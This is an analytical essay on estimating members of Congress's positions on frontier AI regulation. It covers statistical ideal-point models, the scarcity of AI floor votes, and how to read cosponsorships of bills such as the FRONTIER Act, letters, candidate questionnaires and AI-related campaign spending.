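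The defence is a good one for groups that keep to the narrower claim, as the Club for Growth Foundation partly does. It publishes the votes and its position on each, and says that a study of floor votes can't account for a member's work in committee or in party meetings. But it also describes a score of 100 as "the highest support for pro-growth policies", which is a broader claim. Members can also agree with a group's position for different reasons. Sanders and Elizabeth Warren both received 12, the lowest Senate score in 2025. Part of that score probably came from Collins's amendment. The Club opposed the amendment because it raised taxes, while many Democrats opposed it because they thought it did too little to repair the bill's health cuts.

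The ACU's "radical left" label for Manchin is much harder to defend on these grounds, because it describes a position, and agreeing with the ACU on only 8% of its chosen votes doesn't make a legislator radical left. An AI safety group with three votes to score could avoid this mistake by publishing how each member voted on each one and why the group cares about it, without a percentage or ranking.

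## Estimating positions statistically from few votes

An ideal-point model can correct some of the artificial extremism in percentage scores because it accounts for where each vote divided the chamber and how sharply. But the researcher has to estimate all of this from the same votes being scored, and an AI group with only three votes has little data for that.

### The spatial model

The model places policies on a line, and each member's ideal point is the policy on that line they like most. Each vote is a choice between the policy a yes would bring about and the one a no would leave in place. Members tend to choose the policy nearer their ideal point, with some randomness for influences the line doesn't capture, such as a favour owed to a colleague. Suppose the line runs from no legal duties on AI developers to very strict ones. A testing bill would move policy to 0.8, and a no vote would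 leave it at −0.2. The midpoint is 0.3, so members with ideal points above that will mostly vote yes and those below it will mostly vote no.

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, derived a formula from this idea. In slightly different notation, it is:

P(yes) = Φ(β·θ − α)

- P(yes) is the probability that a given member votes yes on a given question.
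- θ (theta) is the member's ideal point.
- β (beta) is the vote's discrimination, which is how strongly the chance of a yes depends on the member's position. It is large when the two policies are far apart and randomness plays a small part. Its sign shows which end of the line a yes vote favours.
- α (alpha) is the vote's difficulty. The higher it is, the less likely a member at any given position is to vote yes.
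- Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and −1 into 16%.

The cutpoint is α/β, because a member there is equally likely to vote yes or no. For the testing bill, β is 2 and α is 0.6 if the random part has a standard deviation of 1. A member at 0.8 then votes yes with probability 84%, a member at 0.3 with probability 50%, and a member at −0.2 with probability 16%. If β were zero, every member would be equally likely to vote yes, and the vote would contain no information about positions.

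Examiners use the same formula to mark tests, with pupils in place of legislators and questions in place of votes. Examiners can try out their questions on other pupils first, but a researcher studying a legislature knows neither the members' positions nor the properties of the votes. If the positions were known, an ordinary regression would give α and β for each vote, and if α and β were known, another regression would give the positions. The program by Clinton and his co-authors therefore starts from arbitrary values and alternates between the two steps many thousands of times, drawing a plausible value for each unknown each time. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each estimate is.

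Statistical estimation works well when there are many votes. In the Senate of 1997–98, 100 senators voted on 534 questions that were not unanimous. That gives 1,168 unknowns to estimate (one per senator and two per question) from up to 53,400 individual votes, or about 46 per unknown. Three questions on AI would give 106 unknowns and at most 300 individual votes, or fewer than three per unknown.

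### Fixing the direction and the scale

Votes alone can't determine the line's zero point, unit or direction. Adding 5 to every ideal point and every policy would leave the distances between them unchanged, and so every predicted vote would stay the same. Doubling all the positions while halving every β would also leave the predictions unchanged, as would swapping left and right. The researcher therefore has to choose all three. One way is to fix two legislators, for example by putting the liberal Ted Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1. Another is to give the whole chamber an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then choose which end is liberal.

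Under the second convention, a score of 0 means that a senator is average for the chamber, not neutral about regulation. If every senator became more supportive of AI regulation by the same amount and the bills became stricter to match, the votes could stay the same, leaving every score unchanged.

Clinton and colleagues faced this problem when they compared the Senate before and after May 2001, when James Jeffords left the Republican Party and gave the Democrats control. They could measure only how senators moved relative to each other. Tom Daschle, who became majority leader, went from about the 10th most liberal senator to about the 41st. The paper suggests that majority leaders may moderate to speak for their party, but the new majority also brought different questions to a vote.

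### NOMINATE and the Bayesian model

The best-known ideal points, the DW-NOMINATE scores, come from an older family of methods that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed. These methods are also spatial but differ from the Bayesian model of Clinton, Jackman and Rivers in several ways. The NOMINATE column gives the usual settings for a one-dimensional scale.

| | NOMINATE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
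| Dislike of distant policies | Levels off with distance | Keeps growing with the square of distance |
| Scale | Every member lies between −1 and 1 | Average 0 and standard deviation 1, or two fixed members |
| Lopsided votes | Drops votes with under 2.5% on the losing side | Keeps all but unanimous votes |
| Short records | Drops members with fewer than 20 votes | Keeps them, with wide uncertainty |
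| Prior assumptions | Built into the program's limits | Stated openly as probabilities |

For a normal Congress, the choice between the Bayesian model and NOMINATE hardly matters. Clinton and his co-authors ran both on the House of 1999–2000, and the two sets of positions had a correlation of 0.996. The Bayesian model used 1,073 votes and NOMINATE used 871, mainly because NOMINATE drops lopsided votes. The extra votes helped to separate the most liberal Democrats from each other.

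With less data, the results depend much more on the prior, the range of values the researcher considers plausible before looking at the votes. Clinton and Jackman (2009), in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, tested this on the 2007 votes that National Journal used to name Barack Obama the most liberal senator, a third of which he had missed. Changing only the prior for the votes' α and β moved his estimated position from −1.37 to −1.84 and nearly doubled its standard deviation, from 0.24 to 0.47. The probability that he was the most liberal senator rose from 0.11 to 0.23, though Bernie Sanders was ahead of him with each prior. NOMINATE performed worse, putting fifteen senators at the ends of the scale, eight of them tied at −1. It placed Debbie Stabenow at −0.91 with a standard error of 1.01, on a scale two units long.

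NOMINATE's default settings would leave nothing to analyse from the floor votes on AI so far. NOMINATE would drop the Senate's 99-to-1 vote because only 1% of the votes were on the losing side, and it would drop the House votes on intimate images and electricity costs for the same reason. The House votes on H.R. 1, the bill on remote access to chips and the bill to help small businesses use AI would remain, but NOMINATE would then exclude every member for having fewer than 20 votes. The Bayesian model would produce scores from these votes, but the researcher's prior would largely determine those scores.

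### How many votes are enough

A short calculation gives a lower limit on the number of votes needed. It uses the logistic curve, which has almost the same shape as Φ but simpler arithmetic. In this version, a vote adds the following information about a member:

information = β² × P(yes) × P(no)

Suppose β is 1.5, so that a member one unit above the cutpoint votes yes 82% of the time. If the cutpoint is exactly at the member's position, yes and no each have a probability of 0.5, and the information from the vote is 2.25 × 0.25, or about 0.56. Each such vote adds that amount to the precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. If a researcher starts with a standard deviation of 1, the precision is also 1. Four votes raise the precision to 3.25 and reduce the standard deviation to about 0.55. Reducing it to 0.3 requires a precision of 11.1, which takes about 18 votes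 in total.

Votes with cutpoints further from the member are worth much less:

| Distance from member to cutpoint | Information per vote | Standard deviation after four votes | Votes needed to reach 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 410 |

A standard deviation of 0.3 is a fairly modest goal. To be 95% confident that two senators differ, a researcher with that much uncertainty about each would need estimates about 0.8 apart, on a scale where the whole chamber's standard deviation is 1. After four votes, the gap would have to be about 1.5. Most pairs of senators from the same party are probably closer than that.

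Eighteen votes is also too low an estimate for a whole chamber, because members hold different positions and each vote has only one cutpoint. If the cutpoints were spread evenly from −2 to 2, a member in the middle would need about 30 votes and a member at 1.5 about 40. These figures assume that the researcher already knows each vote's cutpoint and discrimination, and that party leaders didn't influence any votes. In practice the researcher has to estimate the cutpoints too, and pressure from leaders makes a party's votes less independent than the formula assumes.

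Adding more lopsided votes does little to improve the estimates. *Monte Carlo Analysis of the Snyder-Groseclose Approach*, an appendix to a paper on party discipline, simulated a House of 435 members casting 1,000 votes. Among the middle sixth of members, estimates from all the votes had a correlation of 0.97 with the true positions, while estimates from only the votes decided by more than 65 to 35 had a correlation of 0.66. (The appendix later calls these the "close votes", but its description of the method shows that they were the lopsided ones, as the geometry also predicts.) This was the worst result of nine simulations, and it came from one with little overlap between the parties and little randomness. In a simulation with more of both, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.87. Still, if Congress keeps passing popular AI bills with a dozen noes, researchers could collect a long list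 of AI votes and learn very little about most members.

### Why a left-right score can't stand in

Members have cast hundreds of votes on other subjects, so a researcher could use their general left-right positions as a substitute for their positions on AI. If left-right scores had a correlation of 0.5 with positions on AI duties, knowing a member's score would reduce the uncertainty about that member's AI position, measured as a standard deviation, from 1 to 0.87. One well-placed AI vote would reduce it to 0.80. At a correlation of 0.9, the left-right score would be as informative as about eight such votes, but nobody knows the actual correlation, because measuring it requires knowing the AI positions.

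The correlation between general ideology and positions on AI safety is probably low among Republicans. Conservative groups have given both Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley perfect scores, yet the two took opposite sides over the moratorium on state AI laws.

A general model can also fit Congress very well overall but fit poorly for the members who interest an AI group. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, found that a one-dimensional model correctly fitted 98% of House votes in 2009–10. It correctly fitted only 80% of votes by Ron Paul, a Republican who opposed foreign military involvement, and 83% of votes by Baron Hill, a Democrat who supported gun rights and was wary of government-run health care. Both men voted consistently on each issue, but one dimension couldn't represent their combination of positions, so the model placed them near the middle.

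Party pressure can also distort the estimates. If leaders persuade members to vote against their own preferences, the standard model attributes those votes to the members' positions and makes the parties look further apart than they are. Clinton and colleagues tried giving each party its own cutpoint on a vote, but this works only if the researcher can identify other votes on which the parties applied no pressure, or at least equal pressure.

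### Borrowing from votes on other issues

Several models combine AI votes with other evidence, using the AI votes as far as possible and the other evidence to fill the gaps. Statisticians call this borrowing information. Suppose hundreds of votes have established a senator's general position, and the model assumes a correlation of 0.8 between general positions and AI positions. Before any AI votes, the estimate of the senator's AI position has a standard deviation of 0.6, or a precision of about 2.8. Three AI votes with ideal cutpoints would add about 1.7 to the precision, so the final estimate would be about 62% borrowed and 38% based on AI votes. If the three votes were lopsided, with cutpoints three units away, they would contribute less than 3%.

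The simplest information to add is a member's party and state. Clinton and Jackman used each senator's party and John Kerry's share of the 2004 presidential vote in the state to inform their estimates from the 2007 votes. Senators from the same state but different parties differed on average by about 1.5 standard deviations, and most estimates became more precise, especially for senators with short or extreme records. This approach is sensible for a general left-right scale because party strongly predicts positions on it. On AI, a Republican with no record on the issue would receive roughly the average position of Republicans from similar states, with a margin of error that looks reasonable. If a researcher then used the scores to study whether party affects positions on AI, the result would partly reflect the party information already built into them.

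Gerrish and Blei estimate a member's position on an issue partly from the member's votes on other issues. They give each member a general position and an adjustment for each of 74 issues. A program uses the text of each bill and subject labels from the Congressional Research Service to estimate what share of the bill concerns each issue. For a bill that is entirely about finance, the member's position is the general position plus the finance adjustment. For a mixed bill, the model weights the adjustments by the shares. It also pulls each adjustment towards zero unless the votes provide good evidence for it, since most members depart from their usual position on only a few issues.

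On a 2009–10 bill praising AmeriCorps, a national service programme, the ordinary model got 31 of 408 votes wrong and the adjusted model got one wrong. The improvement was much smaller on votes that the researchers had held back as a test. The adjustments improved the placement of 14,347 of these votes relative to the cutpoint, worsened 8,304 and made no difference to 5.7 million. With only a handful of AI votes, the pull towards zero would keep nearly every member's adjustment close to zero, so their estimated AI positions would be more or less their left-right positions.

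Lauderdale and Clark (2014), in *Scaling Politically Meaningful Dimensions Using Texts and Votes*, give each voter a separate position on each issue instead of a single general position. A vote on a case that is 35% about one issue and 65% about another depends on the voter's two positions in those proportions. The model pulls each voter's positions towards that voter's average across all issues. They tested it on 4,321 Supreme Court decisions and settled on 24 issues, or about 180 decisions per issue. They warn that with too many issues "we will have only a few votes on each issue" and too little data to learn much about any of them. An AI category in Congress would also start with only a few votes.

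Taking the issue shares from the text helps with H.R. 1. The moratorium was a small part of the bill, so the model would treat the vote as mostly about taxes and spending, and the vote would hardly affect anyone's estimated AI position. A researcher who labelled H.R. 1 by hand as an AI vote would give it far too much influence. But text length is a crude guide to what mattered to members. A single paragraph on preemption could determine many members' votes on a long bill about testing, and different members could be voting on different parts of the bill. Lauderdale and Clark have to assume that all members respond to the same mixture of issues, because otherwise the positions would not be comparable.

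Shin (2024), in *Measuring Issue Specific Ideal Points from Roll Call Votes*, argues that estimating positions from one issue's votes alone discards useful information and makes issues hard to compare. Shin's model uses all the votes to place members on a map with more than one dimension. The researcher labels the votes by issue, and the model uses each issue's votes to fit a line across the map in the direction that best represents that issue. A member's position on the issue is the nearest point on that line. Applied to the House in the 1890s, the model showed a regional division over monetary policy that cut across the parties.

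This approach might help measure positions on AI. If members' other votes already divide populists from supporters of big business, a few AI votes might be enough to show that AI follows the same division, and the researcher could then place every member on AI. But the members' positions on the map would still come almost entirely from votes on other subjects. Two senators with nearly identical records on everything else would receive nearly identical AI positions, even if one was campaigning for mandatory testing and the other against it. A few lopsided AI votes would also leave the direction of the line very uncertain.

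Anyone who publishes AI positions from such a model could run it a second time without the AI votes. If the positions barely change, readers should know that they are predictions from votes on other issues. Such predictions may still be useful, but they can't identify members who break with the usual pattern, and those are often the members people most want to find on a new issue.

### When both ends oppose the middle

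All of these models assume that the chance of a yes vote rises or falls steadily along a scale. This assumption fails when members at both ends oppose a moderate bill, one side because it goes too far and the other because it doesn't go far enough.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, found that in the House of 2019–20, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and three other left-wing Democrats, known as the Squad, often voted against their party because its bills weren't liberal enough. Republicans voted against the same bills because they were too liberal. DW-NOMINATE placed Ocasio-Cortez to the right of about 90% of House Democrats, close to the middle of the chamber, and the model of Clinton, Jackman and Rivers also made the Squad look moderate. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) explains that a member who often votes with the other party gets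 a position closer to that party.

The alternative model distinguishes four underlying responses to a bill. On AI, they might be "no, too weak", "yes, but I wanted more", "yes, but I wanted less" and "no, too strict". The public record shows only yes or no, so the model adds the two kinds of yes together and the two kinds of no together. Members closest to the bill are then the most likely to vote yes, and the chance falls with distance in either direction. For bills at one end of the scale, the model behaves much like the standard one. It fitted the House votes better and identified the Squad as the most liberal members. The researchers estimate that the standard model couldn't represent the voting pattern in nearly 17% of that House's roll calls. In both chambers over seven Congresses, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three.

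The allies who opposed AI preemption had varied reasons, but these mostly weren't opposites, since they came down to letting states regulate AI. The alliance looks similar at first only because it included both Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who belong near each other on a scale from less to more AI regulation. A model that allowed for opposition from both ends could wrongly place them at opposite ends of that scale.

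The alliance doesn't fit the pattern on a left-right scale either. Nearly all Democrats opposed the moratorium, including the moderates, so the middle of the chamber didn't vote against the two ends. A second dimension describes the split among Republicans better, with populists and defenders of states' rights on one side and Cruz's allies on the other. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery know of no version of their model that handles more than one dimension.

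The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which mixed federal oversight with preemption, is a more likely candidate for opposition from both extremes. Some members might have voted no because it would have protected the public too little, and others because they wanted no new duties at all. Suppose that supporters of strict rules and opponents of all rules each had a 70% chance of voting no, that members in between had a 20% chance, and that a researcher considered all three positions equally likely beforehand. After a no vote, each extreme would have a probability of 44% and the middle 12%. Averaging the two extremes would place the member in the middle, the least likely position. To choose between the extremes, the researcher would need other votes or the member's explanation of this one.

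### Adding interest groups to the scale

Interest groups also take public positions on bills. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2020), in *Polarized Pluralism*, treated a group's support or opposition as a vote and estimated the positions of more than 2,600 groups and 950 members of Congress together. They could place both on the same scale because the groups had taken positions on bills that members had voted on. The groups varied and had little conservative lean overall, but the lean reappeared when the researchers gave more weight to groups that spent more on campaigns and lobbying.

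AI groups and companies could provide similar data, since many of them have publicly supported or opposed AI bills. Their positions could help interpret a senator's vote. If companies that want no new duties and safety groups both opposed a bill, a no vote would be ambiguous, but if only those companies opposed it, a no vote would be fairly good evidence that the senator opposes binding duties. Groups could also fix the direction and scale of the estimated positions, and two organisations with long, consistent records on frontier regulation might be better reference points than any two senators.

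Groups' positions might also link legislatures that share no members. An organisation that took a position on California's SB 1047 and later on the federal bills of 2026 would help put them on one scale. This would work only if the organisation judged the state and federal bills by the same standard. Companies in particular may object to a state law but accept an equally strict federal one. Groups also choose which bills to comment on, so a researcher can't treat their silence as neutrality.

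A large number of group positions would improve the estimates of a bill's α and β, but they would add no information about a member who hasn't acted, and they can't separate two senators who have voted identically on every AI question. The frontier bills of 2026 have had no floor votes, so a joint scale of groups and members would need some other act by members on the same bills, and the most widely available one is cosponsorship.

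## Reading cosponsorships, letters and questionnaires

A senator can cosponsor a frontier AI bill by having an aide contact the sponsor's office, which takes a few minutes, though having their name on the bill may cause trouble later. Signing a letter involves about the same effort and risk. Answering a questionnaire takes more staff time and leaves a written promise that an opponent can quote. To interpret any of these acts, a researcher needs to know how much effort and political risk it involved and who had the chance to do it, because a member whom nobody asked looks the same as one who refused.

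### What a signature on a bill commits a member to

A Senate bill has only one sponsor, even when the press names two, and everyone else on the list is a cosponsor. The Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of Senate Bills* (2018) describes how the list grows. Before the bill is introduced, senators ask the sponsor's office to add them. After that, adding or removing a name requires unanimous consent. The "Dear Colleague" letters that advertise a bill may go to every office or only to some. A sponsor who wants equal numbers from each party at introduction can make willing cosponsors wait.

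Some sponsorships and cosponsorships are weak evidence of a legislator's position. A senator may introduce a bill "by request", for example as a courtesy to the president, and coders should exclude these sponsorships. Members may also cosponsor a bill without knowing what is in it. Everett Dirksen, then the Senate Republican leader, said in 1967 that he might not know what was in a fifty-page bill, but that after a good enough sales talk he was likely to say, "All right, go ahead and add my name." Members face thousands of bills in each Congress, so they specialise in their own committees' subjects and rely on cues for the rest (Box-Steffensmeier 2019). A signature from someone on a committee that handles AI probably reflects more knowledge than one from a member who was following an ally or an interest group.

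Bernhard and Sulkin (2013), in *Commitment and Consequences*, argue that cosponsorship works as a pledge, which lets members make deals with each other. If so, members should rarely vote against a bill they have cosponsored, and colleagues should punish those who do by withholding support from their bills. Bernhard and Sulkin examined every cosponsorship decision in eight Congresses, from 1989 to early 2005, and found patterns that fit this account.

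Dirksen's remark supports them more than it first seems to. He added that he could take his name off a bill he came to dislike, but that one doesn't wish to offend a fellow senator. If members typically join bills easily and find it awkward to withdraw, a cosponsorship is better evidence of how a member will vote than of what the member thinks.

Members sometimes vote against bills they cosponsored, occasionally in large numbers. When the House passed the USA Freedom Act, a bill to limit government surveillance, in May 2014, 76 of its 152 cosponsors voted no. Kirkland and Harden (2016), in *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures*, studied cosponsorships and final votes from 46 state lower chambers and the US House, and found that such reversals are most likely when party leaders and constituents want different things. In some of their examples, leaders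 had openly opposed the bill, while in others they had wanted to change it drastically and hold the vote on a weaker version. A member who signs a strong bill and then votes against a weaker version may not have changed position, so a coder should compare the two texts before recording a reversal.

### Early signers and missing names

The date of a signature matters too. *Dynamics of Cosponsorship* (Kessler and Krehbiel, 1996) compared two explanations of why members sign. Members might sign as an easy way to show voters their position, as Mayhew's account suggests, or to send colleagues a message about the bill. In the House of 1993–94, members at both ends of the political spectrum were more likely than moderates to be among a bill's first supporters, and the difference shrank as the bill aged. Kessler and Krehbiel thought this timing fitted the second explanation better.

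Their finding is about left-right ideology, so early supporters of an AI bill won't necessarily have the strongest views on AI. But it is a good reason not to treat a new bill's early supporters as representative of everyone who will eventually support it. Later signers may also be reacting to who has already signed. Schilling, Matthews and Kreitzer argue that whether state legislators cosponsor a bill depends on the type of bill and the parties of those already on it. A Republican might refuse to be the first in their party to join twenty Democrats on a bill, then sign once five other Republicans have, without changing their position on it.

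Missing names are harder to interpret. Desposato, Kearney and Crisp (2011), in *Using Cosponsorship to Estimate Ideal Points*, concluded that estimates of members' positions based on cosponsorships instead of roll calls are only as good as the researcher's assumptions about how the signatures came about, and that the necessary assumptions are strong and often unrealistic. A no vote on a roll call is an act of opposition, but members may be missing from a cosponsor list because they oppose the bill, support it but were never asked to sign, like the idea but dislike one clause, or have never heard of it.

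Treating a missing cosponsorship as opposition can badly misclassify legislators. In mid-2026, 97 senators had not signed on to the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley wrote with Blumenthal. Counting them as opponents would put Bernie Sanders, who was planning a bill to ban superintelligence, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat who later introduced a licensing bill of his own, in the same group as senators who want no new rules. When so few supporters sign on to a bill, a missing signature should hardly change the estimate of a legislator's position.

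### The frontier bills

The table covers the main federal proposals. Its last column shows which of the five AI questions a legislator's support for each proposal is evidence about.

| Proposal | Backers | Main provisions | Evidence on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (R); two cosponsors in mid-2026, one from each party | Compulsory federal testing of the largest models | Binding duties |
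| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D); no cosponsor list, as a draft | Audits twice a year; three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Binding duties and preemption together |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D), with four cosponsors at introduction | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside assessors, power to suspend a model, preemption | Binding duties and preemption together |
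| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Trahan (D) | Federal evaluations and power to block a model, but no binding safety standards | Binding duties, in a milder form |
| SAFE AI Act, draft, late 2026 | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D) and Maloy (R); no cosponsor list, as a draft | Safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties, emergency power to stop a model | Binding duties |
| MONITOR Act, late 2026 | Schiff (D) | Government approval before release | Binding duties, in a strict form |

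Hawley's bill is the easiest to interpret, because senators who cosponsor it are backing compulsory tests, whatever their reasons. According to *S. 2938*, a page on the bill-tracking site Legisletter, the bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. A developer who stayed out or released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover loss of control and models that deceive their operators. The programme would also consider damage to jobs and civil liberties, so a senator could support the bill for those reasons.

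The bill's two cosponsors were Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and a senator from Tennessee. People already attach Blumenthal's name to the bill, so only one other senator had joined in about nine months. One of the 28 members of the Commerce Committee, to which the Senate had referred the bill, had signed on.

Three different texts led to the FRONTIER Act, and a coder has to note which one a member supported. The longest is the Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions a safety group's complaint that it did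 too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A member could therefore have withheld support because the draft overrode state laws, was too weak, or imposed any duties at all.

The July bill was narrower but still demanding. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) summarises it as requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The very largest would also need a licensed outside assessor to report on their handling of catastrophic risk at least every six months. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then under a 90-day order. The bill also stopped states from adding new transparency requirements about such risks. Its cosponsors accepted all these provisions together, so they may not support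 Trahan's revision, which drops the limit on stronger state laws and which Hashim and colleagues call the least prescriptive of the three serious bills now under consideration.

The SAFE AI Act has a similar timing problem. On November 19, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presented only an outline, and Don Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text. No other member could have cosponsored the bill yet, so the lack of other cosponsors doesn't show where members stand on it.

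The sponsors' statements help separate support for a policy from concern about the danger. Jacobs talked about models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and about stopping dangerous ones in an emergency. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said that companies should show they have "done their homework" before wide release, and stressed that Utah could set its own safeguards. Both clearly support binding duties and oppose overriding state law, but Jacobs revealed much more about how serious she thinks the danger is, while Maloy revealed very little. Party leaders might also pressure a member like Maloy if the bill reached a vote while Trump opposed it, so her vote is less certain than her stance.

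Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than the other two current bills by creating a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. A scale of positions should rank the act above compulsory testing. But a senator who refused to cosponsor it might object only to licensing and accept every duty in Hawley's bill.

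Lesser-known bills can reveal the positions of members who haven't sponsored the prominent ones. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, leads the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days to report certain dangerous events. He and Ted Lieu also lead the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to Steptoe, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Sponsoring two bills that impose closely related duties is better evidence of a member's position than one signature, and no floor vote in Congress has revealed as much about Moran's.

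Cosponsorship of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to halt data centre construction is harder to interpret. The halt would last until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release and the law protected workers and electricity customers. A legislator who cosponsored the bill because of local power bills would appear to support pre-release approval.

Supporters can cosponsor any of these bills, but opponents have almost nothing comparable to sign. The closest example in Steptoe's tracker is a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that would shield some AI developers from civil lawsuits if they met certain conditions. But a member could support that limit on liability and also support compulsory testing. A measure based on cosponsorships will therefore identify some supporters of duties on frontier AI developers and hardly any opponents.

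When the new Congress begins in January 2027, sponsors will have to collect cosponsors again, so researchers can see which returning members sign the same text a second time. Those who do, after a year of lobbying and headlines, have shown a more settled position than members who signed once. If a returning member doesn't sign again, researchers would need to ask the office why, because the member may have changed position or may have just missed the request.

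### Letters and who organises them

On June 16, 2026, about 200 state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose the three-year freeze on state laws in the Great American AI Act. They wanted states to be able to protect children from chatbots, artists from having their work copied, and communities from data centres built without their say. They also mentioned privacy and new cyber risks, but not catastrophe or loss of control. The letter is therefore good evidence of the signers' views on preemption, but provides almost none about their views on frontier duties. The signers also had a reason to oppose the freeze that had little to do with AI, because it would have taken away some of their power as state legislators.

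Where the signatures come from depends heavily on who asked for them. Vermont's 180-member legislature supplied 28, while California's 120-member legislature supplied one, although it had passed both SB 1047 and SB 53. Texas and Florida supplied none. It is much more likely that somebody in Vermont asked more colleagues than that Vermont's legislators care that much more about state AI laws than California's do. The letter also omits the signers' parties, so anyone comparing Republicans with Democrats would have to look those up.

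A letter about one narrow proposal can reveal much more. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, a bill that consisted almost entirely of duties related to frontier AI, though some may have objected only to its drafting. Letters from a fixed group, such as the members of one committee, are also easier to use. If twelve of fifteen committee Democrats sign, the other three almost certainly had the chance, so the fact that they didn't is at least weak evidence of their positions.

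### Asking candidates directly

Questionnaires avoid part of this problem because everyone gets the same questions, including challengers who have never held office. Before the 2026 midterms, Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, began asking candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general to state their positions. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* lists the topics as transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblowers, and the division of power between Washington and the states. These topics cover most of the five questions about AI, so a researcher should score the answers separately. The answers on transparency and whistleblowers are probably the most relevant to duties on frontier developers.

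The Center for Humane Technology's *Voter Guide* gives voters five questions to ask candidates, with a key for marking the replies green, yellow or red. The questions cover communities' say over AI, the lack of regulation, job losses, companies' accountability for harmful products, and children. None is about catastrophic risk, though a candidate could bring it up in answering the question on regulation.

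The colours also mix knowledge with position. In the Center for Humane Technology's key, green means that the candidate understands the problem, has workable solutions and puts the public interest first. Yellow means that the candidate is broadly aware of the problem but may not know what to do about it. Red means that the candidate dismisses the problem and may be repeating the industry's arguments. None of the colours fits a thoughtful opponent of new regulation who accepts that the risks are real but thinks existing law covers them. A candidate who strongly favours regulation but knows nothing about it gets a yellow. The Center also publishes a companion guide advising campaigns on how to talk about AI, so candidates who have read it will know what kind of answer earns a green.

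Many candidates never answer questionnaires. Vote Smart, a nonpartisan voter-information group, has for many years sent candidates a long questionnaire on a wide range of issues, called the Political Courage Test. Participation declined over time, and candidates who refused commonly said that opponents would use their answers in attack advertisements. Vote Smart began to fill some of the gaps by inferring positions from votes and public statements, which is reasonable as long as readers can tell which answers were inferred.

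Refusals can distort a result when supporters and opponents reply at different rates. Suppose a researcher asks 100 candidates about compulsory testing, which 50 support and 50 oppose. If 60% of the supporters reply but only 20% of the opponents do, the researcher gets 30 yeses and 10 noes and reports 75% support. If 40% of each group had replied, the response rate would have been the same, but the reported support would have been the correct 50%. The researcher therefore can't tell from the response rate alone how large the error is. With 30 yeses, 10 noes and 60 refusals, the researcher can be certain only that between 30 and 90 of the 100 candidates support testing.

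To narrow that range, a researcher needs some idea of who declines to answer. A candidate with a comfortable lead has little to gain by answering, while a little-known challenger may welcome the attention. Opponents of regulation will probably be less likely to reply to an AI safety group, and supporters less likely to reply to an industry group. A researcher can check some of this by comparing the earlier votes, signatures and statements of candidates who answered with those of candidates who didn't. If the two groups differ, the answers don't represent the candidates as a whole.

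### Money and the answers

Both sides in AI politics were offering candidates money. Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and Anthropic had just backed it when Axios reported on its questionnaire. Its rival, Leading the Future, wants to end the patchwork of state AI rules. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm a16z support it. Leading the Future was directing $5 million to Representative Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida. The state's sitting governor, Ron DeSantis, favoured consumer protections against AI.

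Most candidates can guess which answers each group wants. Some will reply only to the group whose money they hope to get, and others will adjust their answers to suit the group. Angela Alsobrooks's answers to Stand With Crypto were a poor guide to some of her Senate votes. Answers a group keeps private are the least reliable, because the candidate can please a donor without voters finding out. They also aren't part of the candidate's public stance. The best check is to compare a published answer with what the candidate said before any money was on offer, or to an audience that wanted the opposite answer.

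A candidate's position on frontier duties can't be inferred from a group's spending either, because the group may back the candidate over other issues. Public First Action's first advertisement supported Marsha Blackburn for her bill on children's online safety and for her preemption bill, which would write into law Trump's call for a national AI framework. One of its allied committees backed Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to keep advanced chips from foreign adversaries, including China.

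The ratings of cost in the following table are rough judgements, and a particular member may face very different pressures.

| Act | Cost to the member | Who can do it | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsoring a bill | High: staff time and public responsibility for the text | Any member, but few do | Finds committed supporters and misses nearly everyone else |
| Releasing a discussion draft | Moderate, since the text can still change | The drafters | Support may not carry over to the final text |
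| Cosponsoring at introduction | Low to join, awkward to leave | Members the sponsor approaches or accepts | Tends to attract members from the political extremes |
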